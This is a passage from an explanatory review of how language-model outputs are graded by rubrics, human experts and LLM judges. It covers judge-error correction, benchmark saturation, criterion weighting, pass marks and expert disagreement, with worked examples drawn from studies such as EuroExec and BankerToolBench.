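The correction can even make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose model A's true pass rate is 80% and model B's is 85%. The judge passes 70% of A's unmet criteria, perhaps because A writes more confidently, but only 30% of B's, so A scores 94% and B scores 89.5%. If the evaluator measures the judge's errors on A and applies the same correction to both models, A's score becomes 80% and B's becomes 65%, which widens A's false lead from 4.5 points to 15.

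In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in a real test, where the corrected comparison confidently favoured the worse model. On the biology questions, one judge's factor *a* − *b* was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. An evaluator should therefore have people mark a sample of answers from each model before applying a correction.

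### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and have approached the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but still low, the paper calls this *stagnation*, which may end when better models arrive.

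Their saturation index compares the scores of the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. Dividing the gap between the scores by the gap's standard error gives a ratio *R*, and the index is exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats benchmark size. The researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as about 32. If the top model on that test scores 90% and the fifth scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which is high. With all 1,000 questions counted, it would be 0.0005, because a 4-point gap on a test that long is statistically clear. When the researchers used the full sizes, the benchmarks' order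 stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for showing that the models on any one benchmark are equal. It also depends on test size by definition, which probably explains part of the finding that longer tests are less saturated.

The 31 benchmarks that asked for free-text answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed answer choices. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation either, although only four benchmarks had private questions. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, since scores on a valid test may bunch together because the models have mastered the task. They built the index for scores such as accuracy, and note that tests graded by a judge need a separate estimate of error.

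### When people's marks bunch together

Human ratings can bunch together too. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten AI systems' answers to 62 open questions, giving 29,140 ratings in all. They compared each answer with an expert's reference answer and scored it from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference) to 5 (completely faithful).

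Eight of the ten systems averaged between 1.8 and 1.9. The paper measures how far answers deviate from the reference, so it calls these scores a ceiling, although they are near the bottom of the rating scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 3, so the raters could use a higher part of the scale.

Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal, because the test may be too small to detect one. The researchers therefore ran *equivalence tests*. They converted the ratings to percentages and decided that a gap under 5 points wouldn't matter. A pair passed if the data ruled out a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. All 28 pairs among the eight systems passed, and 24 also passed with a stricter limit of 3 points.

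The published margins of error don't fit this result. The test the paper describes treats each system's scores as a separate sample, and with these margins the gap between Llama and Qwen could be as large as 6.6 points. Comparing the two systems question by question would be more precise, because they tended to do badly on the same questions, and would support the 5-point limit.

Even a sound equivalence test shows only that the systems are equally close to one reference answer. Two answers can both be far from the reference while one is much better. Aledhari and colleagues accept that a correct answer may get a low mark because it is organised differently from the reference. GPT-5.2, the model behind two of the eight systems, is unlikely to have given mostly poor answers. Marking against several references would help, as would asking the raters which of two answers they prefer.

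### Harder questions, and more of them

If the questions are too easy, the obvious remedy is to use harder ones. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) chose questions by *discrimination screening*. A judge that was not used in the later grading scored several models' answers to each candidate question, and Anand kept the questions on which the models' scores differed most.

In a pilot with 15 systems, screening raised the variance between systems from 0.003 to 0.696. The effect was smaller in the main study, where differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variation in marks on the screened questions, compared with about 4.5% on MT-Bench. But they made up 19.2% on Arena-Hard, a public set of difficult requests that Anand hadn't screened, so well-chosen hard questions may distinguish between systems just as well without screening. Keeping only questions that particular models failed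 would put those models at a disadvantage in any later comparison.

A harder task can also spread scores out because the judge misapplies the criteria. When Fahimi and colleagues had models summarise several related documents in fewer than 100 words, the average hallucination scores fell from almost 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. But when the researchers read 30 of the low-scoring summaries, they found few invented claims. The judge had compared each short summary with a much longer reference text and treated missing details as unsupported claims. The model that most often broke the word limit received the highest overall scores.

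Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point, because judges differ in which models they favour. If one judge likes a model's style, it will like that style on the thousandth question too. With a single judge, reliability can't rise above this limit:

limit = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance from judges favouring different models)

Anand estimates the limit for MT-Bench questions at 0.798 with a single judge from a panel of six current models. One such judge could not reach the usual standard of 0.80 with any number of questions, but five judges could reach it with 30. Those figures come from a general 0-to-5 rubric. In a matched comparison with eight judges, using MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Improving the instructions before adding more questions would therefore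 be sensible.

### Stricter criteria

A criterion that every answer meets adds the same points to every score, so it can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) describes an automatic way to find such criteria and write harder ones. The method takes five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, then subtracts the weaker model's pass rate on each criterion from the stronger model's. If the difference is near zero, the criterion doesn't separate the two models. The method removes criteria with a clearly negative difference, because they may reward the wrong thing.

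In the next step, which is the most relevant to a ceiling, a model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion in the rubric. A second model, which is given the question and the answer but not the rubric, lists what the answer still lacks, and these omissions become new criteria. For the free-bus question, an answer might mention petrol prices and propose a comparison with another city, but not explain what result would count against the free buses. Explaining this could become a new criterion, and a full score would then be stronger evidence of a good answer.

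Across the benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, agreement with the experts' rubrics on how to rank answers was 9% higher for these rubrics than for the best rival method. But the method behind these rubrics assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. If that model also writes longer answers, criteria that reward length will seem to separate better answers from worse ones.

Evaluators shouldn't discard a criterion just because every current model meets it. For example, a medical answer must not recommend a fatal dose, even if no model has done so for a year. Evaluators can make such a criterion a separate pass-or-fail requirement, so that they still detect dangerous answers without raising every model's average score.

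### Pairwise comparison

A judge that would give two answers 9 out of 10 may still pick the better one when comparing them directly. Anand compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 questions, using four judges and showing each pair of answers in both orders. The judges' verdicts on which systems were better agreed so closely that the single-judge limit rose to 0.986. The sample was small, but the lower end of the estimate, 0.934, is well above the 0.798 for scoring MT-Bench answers separately.

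Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Showing both orders and averaging the results balances out this effect but doubles the number of comparisons.

Pairwise comparison still needs many questions. When one judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, Anand estimates that the smallest detectable difference in win rate is 19 points with 30 questions and 10 points with 500. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points.

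Win rates can also reach a ceiling. If every current model beats GPT-4o mini 98% of the time, the comparison is no more useful than a rubric on which they all score 98%. The baseline should be about as good as the models under test, or the models should be compared directly with each other.

No method should separate answers that are equally good. A judge that must pick a winner will choose between them, perhaps based on length or style, so the grading should allow ties. If careful experts also see no difference, and an equivalence test rules out any gap large enough to matter, a company in ServiceNow's position can choose the cheaper model.

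## Whether the weights on criteria change the result

A rubric's author also has to decide how much each criterion counts. The bus checklist gives five points for naming another possible cause and two for the remark about new passengers, but another author might have chosen differently. Two experiments from October 2026 report different effects from changing the weights, but their results are mostly compatible because they started from different baselines. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that carefully derived weights pick the preferred answer up to 5.79% more often than equal weights do. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds no consistent gain from changing the weights.

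### Weights derived from pairs of criteria

Yang and colleagues object to equal weights because several minor criteria can together count for more than an essential one. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the rubric gives equal credit for the right city, a heading and a friendly closing. A wrong answer with the heading and closing scores 2/3, while "Paris" alone scores 1/3. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because three criteria that reward the same recommendation triple its weight.

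Yang and colleagues expect weights to be unreliable if a model assigns them to the whole list at once, so their method has GPT-4.1 compare two criteria at a time. For each pair, the model picks the criterion that matters more for the question or replies that neither does. The method presents each pair in both orders and counts a preference only if the two replies agree. A program then records the preferred criterion as a fixed number of times as important as the other.

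Here is how this would work for the bus checklist's three positive criteria, if the fixed ratio is 2 and the model ranks them in the order shown:

| | Other cause | Comparison | New passengers | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other cause** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49% |
| **Comparison** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 31% |
| **New passengers** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 20% |

The weights come from the table's *principal eigenvector*, a standard way to turn a table of ratios into one set of numbers. With three criteria, the calculation is to multiply the entries in each row, take the cube root, and scale the results to add up to 100%. The cube roots are 1.59, 1 and 0.63, and the resulting weights are very close to the checklist's 5, 3 and 2 points.

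The replies can also contradict each other. If the model ranks the other cause above the comparison, the comparison above the passengers, and the passengers above the other cause, no set of weights fits all three replies. When the contradictions are serious enough, the model reviews every pair again and can see its earlier reasons. The program keeps the new replies only if they are more consistent.

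Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs. Within each set, every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so only the weights differed. The table shows how often the preferred answer got the higher score:

| Answer pairs | Equal weights | Weights assigned all at once | Less weight for overlap | Weights from pairs of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
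| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

The 5.79% is the relative gain in the last row, a rise of 4.2 percentage points from 72.0% to 76.2%. On the other five sets, the gains from the new weights were between 1.3 and 2.9 points.

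These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the fixed ratio and the threshold for a review separately for each set. The ratio seems to matter little, since every value they tried from 2 upwards gave good results. The choice of judge matters more. When GPT-4.1 mini supplied the verdicts, the gain on precise instructions fell to 0.8 points, and on ResearchQA the new weights did slightly worse than equal ones. On JudgeBench, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised accuracy with equal weights from 58.9% to 80.2%, far more than any change of weights did.

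The method is also expensive. Ten criteria need 90 requests for each question, though the weights then serve for every answer to it.

### The experiment that found no gain

Qian and colleagues also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, and combined the verdicts in four ways. The simplest was a weighted average over a flat list of criteria. The second used a tree, which groups related criteria under broader qualities and combines the scores level by level. The other two added to each of these the scheme that Yang and colleagues also tested, which gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts overlap.

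| Way of combining verdicts | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | Judge: Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat list, less weight for overlap | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree, less weight for overlap | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The flat list already weights each criterion by an importance from 1 to 5, assigned by the model that wrote the rubric. None of the more elaborate schemes clearly beats it, so they added little to simple weights. The experiment can't show whether simple weights are better than equal ones.

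The two experiments roughly agree where they make the same comparison. On RubricBench, Yang and colleagues found that reducing the weight of overlapping criteria was only 0.2 points better than assigning all the weights at once. Qian and colleagues found a loss of 1.0 point with one judge and a gain of 0.3 with the other. Yang and colleagues gained a further 1.5 points on RubricBench by comparing criteria in pairs, a method Qian and colleagues didn't test.

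Ties may explain part of the gain over equal weights. Two answers that each meet four of six equally weighted criteria get the same score, and Yang and colleagues give half credit for a tie. Unequal weights break many of these ties. If a tenth of all pairs are tied and the weights break all of those ties, 70% of them correctly, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points even if no other result changes. The 1-to-5 weights in the other experiment would already have broken many ties, leaving less to gain. Counting the ties under each scheme would show how much they contribute to the gain.

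Weights may have a larger effect in training, where a model learns from many small differences in score. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately with each kind of weights and tested it on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-corrected win rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the new ones. GPT-4.1 both supplied the new weights and judged the test, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

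### Why many weightings give nearly the same ranking

Older research on psychological tests would predict small gains from weighting. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, describes a theorem that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. Under this theorem, almost any positive weighting gives nearly the same result if a score has enough parts and they are positively correlated.

Wainer added that equal weights often predict an outcome almost as well as the best possible weights. Suppose the best weight for a single predictor is 0.9, with the predictor and outcome both measured in standard deviations. Using 0.8 or 1.0 instead explains only 1% less of the variance in the outcome. Equal weights also avoid fitting some of the chance features of a small sample, because they aren't estimated from it. Dawes (1979) presents evidence in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision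 making* that even equal or intuitively chosen weights predict better than an expert's overall impression.

An invented rubric shows how the theorem works. Half of its criteria count five times as much as the other half. Every criterion has the same spread, and every pair of criteria has the same correlation, *r*. With *k* criteria and weights that add up to 1, the correlation between this weighted score and an equally weighted one is:

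correlation = √{[*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*] ÷ [*r* + (1 − *r*) × sum of squared weights]}

| Correlation between criteria | 10 criteria | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When the criteria are correlated, an answer that meets many of the heavily weighted ones usually meets many of the others too, so it scores well with or without the weights. Adding more criteria doesn't reduce the effect of the weights if the criteria are unrelated.

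*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Experienced bankers wrote an average of 150 criteria per task and weighted each one 1, 3, 5 or 10. The researchers recalculated the ranking with equal weights, with a flatter scale and with a much steeper one (1, 9, 25 and 100). They also tripled the weight of each of the six categories of criteria in turn. GPT-5.4 came first every time, and the only change in the ranking was that the third and fourth models, which scored 53.6% and 53.2%, sometimes swapped places.

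Both of the theorem's conditions can fail for a rubric. A rubric may have only a few criteria, and some qualities of an analysis, such as completeness and brevity, conflict. Even when two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.96, analyses with similar scores can change places in the ranking.

### Nominal and effective weight

The *nominal weight* is the one that the designer assigns. The *effective weight* is the share of the differences in the composite score that a part actually produces. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, explain how far apart the two can be. They give this definition:

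effective weight = covariance of the weighted part with the composite ÷ variance of the composite

If the criteria are uncorrelated, each one's share of the variance in the total score is proportional to (nominal weight × standard deviation)². Suppose accuracy has a nominal weight of 60% and style 40%, and the standard deviation across models is 0.01 for accuracy scores and 0.10 for style scores.

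accuracy: (0.60 × 0.01)² = 0.000036

style: (0.40 × 0.10)² = 0.0016

Accuracy then accounts for 0.000036 ÷ 0.001636, or about 2%, of the variance in the composite. The composite therefore ranks models almost entirely by style, even though accuracy carries most of the weight. A criterion that every model meets has no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight, and ServiceNow's nearly constant hallucination scores would have very little.

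Correlation between the parts also affects their effective weights. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a dean rates lecturers on publications, teaching and administrative work, and weights all three equally. If publications have seven times the variance of each of the others and the three are uncorrelated, the effective weight of publications is 78%. The dean could correct this by *standardising* the parts (rescaling them to have the same spread). But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has an effective weight of 39%, and publications have 23%. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the same point about equally weighted parts in general.

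When criteria repeat each other, the content they share therefore gets more weight than anyone assigned to it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the clinicians who write the rubric merge or separate overlapping criteria so that no medical claim earns points twice.

Paruolo and colleagues, who measured influence slightly differently, examined six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the parts' actual influence on the index. In most cases, the parts were correlated in such a way that no set of positive weights could give them their stated importance.

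Forcing the two kinds of weight to match isn't always right. In the example with accuracy and style, accuracy would need a nominal weight of about 92% to produce 60% of the variance. The composite would then magnify accuracy differences of 0.01, which may be due to chance. Nominal weights also set how much of one criterion makes up for another. With weights of 60% and 40%, one extra point of accuracy counts as much as 1.5 points of style. That can be a sensible judgment even when all the models are equally accurate, but it doesn't show which criterion decided the ranking.

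### When the weights decide who leads

The weights matter most when each model leads on a different part. Suppose model A scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.60 on depth, while model B scores 0.80 and 0.75:

| Weight on accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 60% | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 70% | 0.810 | 0.785 |

A leads B by 0.10 on accuracy and trails by 0.15 on depth, so it comes first only if accuracy has a weight above 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.10), or 60%. Someone who prefers A could defend a weight of 70%, and someone who prefers B could defend 50%.

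Something similar happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' training experiment, where ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness and fell by 0.85 for factual correctness. If only those two qualities counted, the weighted average rating would have risen as long as completeness had more than 44% of the weight.

If one model is better on every part, no set of positive weights can reverse the order. This explains a result from Park and Han's study of Korean essays by students and language models. The rubric gave 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. As a check, the researchers recalculated the totals with the three parts weighted equally:

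| Writer | Content (40) | Organisation (10) | Expression (50) | Original total | Equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 29.17 | 9.89 | 36.89 | 75.94 | 81.86 |
| GPT-4o | 26.56 | 9.67 | 37.89 | 74.11 | 79.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.56 | 8.11 | 36.78 | 69.44 | 72.02 |
| Solar | 24.56 | 8.67 | 34.44 | 67.67 | 72.31 |
| Students | 20.17 | 5.44 | 27.83 | 53.44 | 53.51 |

Solar and Llama swap places. They tied on content, but Llama scored higher on expression and Solar scored higher on organisation, which now counts for a third of the total instead of a tenth. The students stay last, as they would with any positive weights on these three parts, because every model scored higher than they did on each part.

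The students' position is less certain when the weights of single criteria change. They had the highest average for creative content, which is worth 10 of the 100 points. If that criterion counted for more than about 44% and the others shrank in proportion, the students would overtake the models' average. Few teachers would give creative content that much weight, and the study's three readers agreed poorly about creativity, so this is a weak argument for ranking the students higher. It does show that changing only the weights of the three broad parts can miss a reversal that depends on the criteria within them.

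The same essays show that a criterion's influence depends on who is being compared. Spelling received the full 10 points in all 72 ratings of the models' essays, so it had no effect on the ranking of the models. But it contributed more than any other criterion to the models' lead over the students.

### Averages and minimum requirements

Every weighted average lets strengths on one criterion offset faults on another. This is reasonable for many qualities, since a reader may accept a plainer style in return for deeper analysis. It's less reasonable for a medical answer that gives nine pieces of good advice and one dangerous dose. High scores elsewhere can't offset a failure to meet a *minimum requirement*. If models had to score at least 0.70 on both accuracy and depth, model A would fail on depth however accurate it was.

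A very large weight has a similar effect. If one criterion counts for more than all the others together, an answer that fails it can't outscore one that meets it. But the failing answer can still get a respectable score, and a high average over many questions can hide the failure. Equal weights do even less to separate serious faults from small ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, acknowledges that its score doesn't capture how serious an error is and can't replace a full safety audit.

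In Lau and colleagues' banking tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, met a little over half of the criteria by weight, but it met all the critical criteria on only 2% of the tasks. Most of the other models did so on 1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. Bankers had reviewed every criterion marked "critical" to confirm that work failing it would be unacceptable to share with a client.

This stricter measure barely separates the models when nearly all of them fail nearly every task. It is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. The judge in this study recognised 93.3% of the criteria that an answer met. If a task had 20 critical criteria and the judge's mistakes were independent, perfect work would pass all 20 only 25% of the time (0.933²⁰). A person should therefore check the failures before anyone relies on such a pass rate. In this study, bankers who rated the files without using the rubric judged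 none of them fit to send without changes, which is separate evidence that the work wasn't good enough.

Lau and colleagues recommend the weighted average for comparing models and add a pass mark for judging whether the work is usable. They set the mark to match the bankers' ratings of work that needed light edits or none. GPT-5.4 reached it on 16% of the tasks. This pass rate is more useful than the 2% for measuring progress, but it again lets good work offset a critical fault.

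### When models miss the criteria that matter most

Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, used weights to show which criteria models fail. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Experts then marked the answers of three models. The study reports an "inversion of clinical priority", because the models met most of the trivial criteria and failed most of the critical ones:

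| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The failures are important. In one case, a blood marker of heart strain had improved since the patient's admission, which was evidence against the original diagnosis of fluid overload. None of the models drew that conclusion.

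The pass rates don't fall steadily as the weights rise, so "inversion" is too strong a word. The models passed critical criteria about as often as those with weights of 3 and 4. Eleven minor criteria stand out as easy, and at least some of them probably concerned format and style, where the models did very well.

The researchers' choice of cases also contributed to the result. They kept a case only if the three models' average score was below 60%. The critical criteria carry 540 of the 768 available points, or 70%, so the models could hardly score that low on a case without failing many of them. One case, about pre-eclampsia, asthma and a twin pregnancy, had a large effect. All three models missed 33 of its 38 critical criteria, whereas all three missed 22 of 70 across the other four cases.

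The weights made no difference to the ranking. If we pool all 184 criteria and count them equally, Gemini meets 33%, GPT-5.4 36% and Claude 45%. With the clinicians' weights, the figures are 31%, 34% and 43%. The breakdown by weight is more informative than either total because it shows that the models fail some criteria that clinicians consider critical. There were only five cases, selected for difficulty, so the breakdown can't show how often this happens in ordinary medical questions.

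### What to publish with a composite score

A report that gives a composite score should also give the score for each part, so that readers can apply their own weights. For models A and B, the four part scores and the 60% break-even point are more informative than either total. The report should also give the spread of each part's scores across the models, to show which parts decided the ranking. It should list any minimum requirements separately, with the number of answers that failed them.

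The report should also give the range of rankings under plausible weights. Lau and colleagues' recalculations are a good example, since they include equal weights, much steeper weights and extra weight for each category. Choosing the range of weights before seeing the results would be better still, for instance by asking several experts separately to divide 100 points among the criteria. If the same model ranks first under every expert's weights, readers can identify the top-scoring model without deciding whose weights are right.

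The scores are also uncertain. Lau and colleagues estimated how often their judge was wrong for each category of criteria, then randomly changed verdicts at those rates and recalculated the ranking 500 times. The first two models never changed places, while the third, fourth and fifth sometimes did. The simulation treats the judge's mistakes as independent, so it wouldn't show whether the judge consistently favours one model's style.

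Uncertainty in the scores also makes the break-even weight uncertain. If B's true lead on depth could be from 0.10 to 0.20, the weight on accuracy above which A comes first could be from 50% to 67%. If the experts' weights for accuracy fall in that range, the evaluation hasn't established which model is better overall, and the report should present A as the more accurate model and B as the deeper one.

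## Experts and a judge grade advice to executives

How close language models come to human experts can depend on the grading method. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts graded advice for executives from six models and from some of the experts themselves. On a general rubric, the best model scored 4.14 out of 5 and the experts 4.33. On checklists for each question, the model met 61.9% of the criteria and the experts 94.9%. But the experts who wrote the answers had also written the checklists, which probably explains much of the larger gap on the checklists.

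### Three grades for the same answer

Sovrano AI, the company behind the study, recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, product management and general business. They wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, and a checklist of 5 to 10 criteria for each question. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain must choose between opening 300 stores in northern Italy, forming a joint venture there, and investing mainly in the chain's German stores.

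Two experts graded each answer without knowing who had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities: knowledge of the field, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication, and practicality of the plan. They also marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, and ranked all the answers to each question. Grading six answers this way took an expert about five hours.

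For 33 of the questions, the author also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind among the models' answers. The study's main table sets these 33 answers beside the models' results on all 413 questions. An appendix gives the fairer comparison, on the same 33 questions:

| Writer | Rubric (1 to 5) | Checklist | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
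| Fable 5 | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.50 | 45.3% | 4.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.16 | 37.8% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.05 | 36.9% | 1.5% |

Every model met fewer criteria on these 33 questions than on the full set, so the main table understates the checklist gap. The gap between the experts and Fable 5 is 40 points on these questions, compared with 33 points in the main table. Their rubric scores differ by only 0.29 points, about the same as the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

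A fluent, sensible answer can score well on a general rubric even if it leaves out most of what the question's author wanted. The first expert gave one model's memo on the grocery chain an average of 4.2 on the rubric but only 2 out of 8 points on the checklist. The second expert rated the memo much lower on the rubric, at 1.8, but gave it a similar checklist score of 1.5.

The human answers came first in the ranking 74% of the time, even though their rubric scores were only slightly higher. This is because a ranking can separate answers with similar marks.

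### How a pass mark widens a gap

Arnal and colleagues combine the rubric and the checklist in a *Solve Rate*. An answer solves a question if it meets two minimum requirements: an average rubric score of at least 3.0 and at least 60% of the checklist. These are the results on all 413 questions:

| Model | Checklist | Solve Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.3% |
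| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 18.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 7 points on the checklist but by 17 on the Solve Rate. This could happen even if every Opus answer scored exactly 7 points less than GPT-5.5's answer to the same question and both models always passed on the rubric. The only questions that GPT-5.5 passed and Opus failed would then be those on which GPT-5.5 scored between 60% and 67%. If 17% of GPT-5.5's answers fell in that band, the Solve Rates would differ by 17 points. This is plausible because a short checklist with half marks allows only a few scores, and every list of 5 to 10 items has at least one possible score in the band.

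The effect is weaker when scores are far from the pass mark. GLM-5.2 leads Mistral Large by 5.1 points on the checklist but by only 2.7 on the Solve Rate, since most answers from both models fail. A pass mark can also reverse the order of two models. On the 33 questions with expert answers, Gemini's Solve Rate was 24.2% and Opus's was 21.2%, a difference of two gradings out of 66, although Opus had the higher average on both the rubric and the checklist.

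The Solve Rate may still be useful to a company that can only use answers above a certain standard. But the study doesn't show that an answer becomes usable at 60%, so readers should give more weight to the checklist averages, or ask for Solve Rates at several pass marks.

### Questions rewritten until a model failed

Before a question entered the test, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered it and a Gemini model checked the answer against the checklist. If Haiku met more than 60% of the criteria on average over five passes, the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Authors needed about 30 attempts on average.

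The study excluded every question on which Haiku's average checklist score was above 60%, which is also the pass mark for the Solve Rate. One rejected question asked which European country a software company should enter first, and Haiku met 96% of the criteria for it. Because of this filter, Fable 5's Solve Rate of 56.9% doesn't estimate what share of ordinary executive questions the model can handle.

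Rewriting the checklist can also lower a model's score without making the question harder. The grocery question asks for a one-page memo that recommends one of the three options. Its checklist also requires details such as the political risk of job cuts, a comparison of labour costs with and without the move into Italy, and a breakdown of capital spending for each of the five years. Another automatic check rejected questions that gave away their checklist items, so a model has to work out what the author considers essential.

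Arnal and colleagues intend this because they want the difficulty to come from judgment. An experienced manager may well expect a memo to cover political risk even if nobody asks for it. The model's memo also had a real weakness that the checklist could catch. The company needed €2.4 billion in extra revenue, but the memo quantified only €1.5 to €1.9 billion of it. Still, another expert might have chosen different requirements, and few people could cover all eight on one page.

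The human answers had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew the checklist. A score of 94.9% shows what someone can achieve after writing the checklist and perhaps revising it many times. An equally experienced person who saw only the question might score much lower. Other experts in the same field could test this by answering the questions without seeing the checklists.

The blind rankings are better evidence than the checklist scores that the human answers were good, because a grader can prefer an answer for reasons that aren't on the checklist. But the same graders filled in the checklists, and their rankings followed their checklist scores fairly closely. Rankings from new graders who had never seen the checklists could show how much of the preference for the human answers remains.

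The ranking of the six models is more secure. The rubric, the checklist and the average rank all give the same order, and the rubric differences between neighbouring models are far too large to be chance. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders also produce nearly the same order. The study also shows that the models often leave out points that a question's author considers essential, but not how far the models are behind an expert who answers the same question without knowing the checklist.

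### What disagreement among experts does to validation

Two experts who graded the same answer often disagreed. The correlation between their scores was 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist.

This disagreement limits how well any judge can appear to do. Both Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, and Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculate the agreement that a perfect scorer would reach with imperfect human marks. For Uto, a perfect scorer is one that always gives the mark that a very large group of markers would give on average. Its correlation with the human marks is:

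highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human marks)

If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two experts is the reliability of one. The reliability of their average is then 2 × 0.29 ÷ (1 + 0.29) = 0.45 for the rubric. Applied to EuroExec, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.29 | 0.52 |
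| A perfect scorer with one expert | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| A perfect scorer with the average of two experts | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A judge can therefore agree with the experts more than they agree with each other just because its marks contain less random error. Even a judge as error-prone as one expert may do so if it is compared with the experts' average, because averaging removes some of the error from their marks. In one of Uto's simulations, the markers' errors had a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Weighted kappa was 0.68 between two markers, but a scorer as error-prone as one of them would reach about 0.75 with their average.

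Agreement between two experts can also be a very easy standard to beat. On 32 EuroExec questions, the word-overlap metric ROUGE had a correlation of 0.37 with the average rubric score, compared with 0.29 between two experts. ROUGE had the advantage of being compared with an average, and its higher correlation doesn't make counting shared words a better way to assess business advice than asking an expert.

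### A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro grade all the models' answers with the same three methods. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which compares how two rankings order each pair of answers. When there are no ties, it is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Six answers form 15 pairs, and a tau of 0.34 means that the two rankings order about 67% of them the same way.

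| Kendall's tau | Ranking | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Judge with one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Judge with the average of the experts | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

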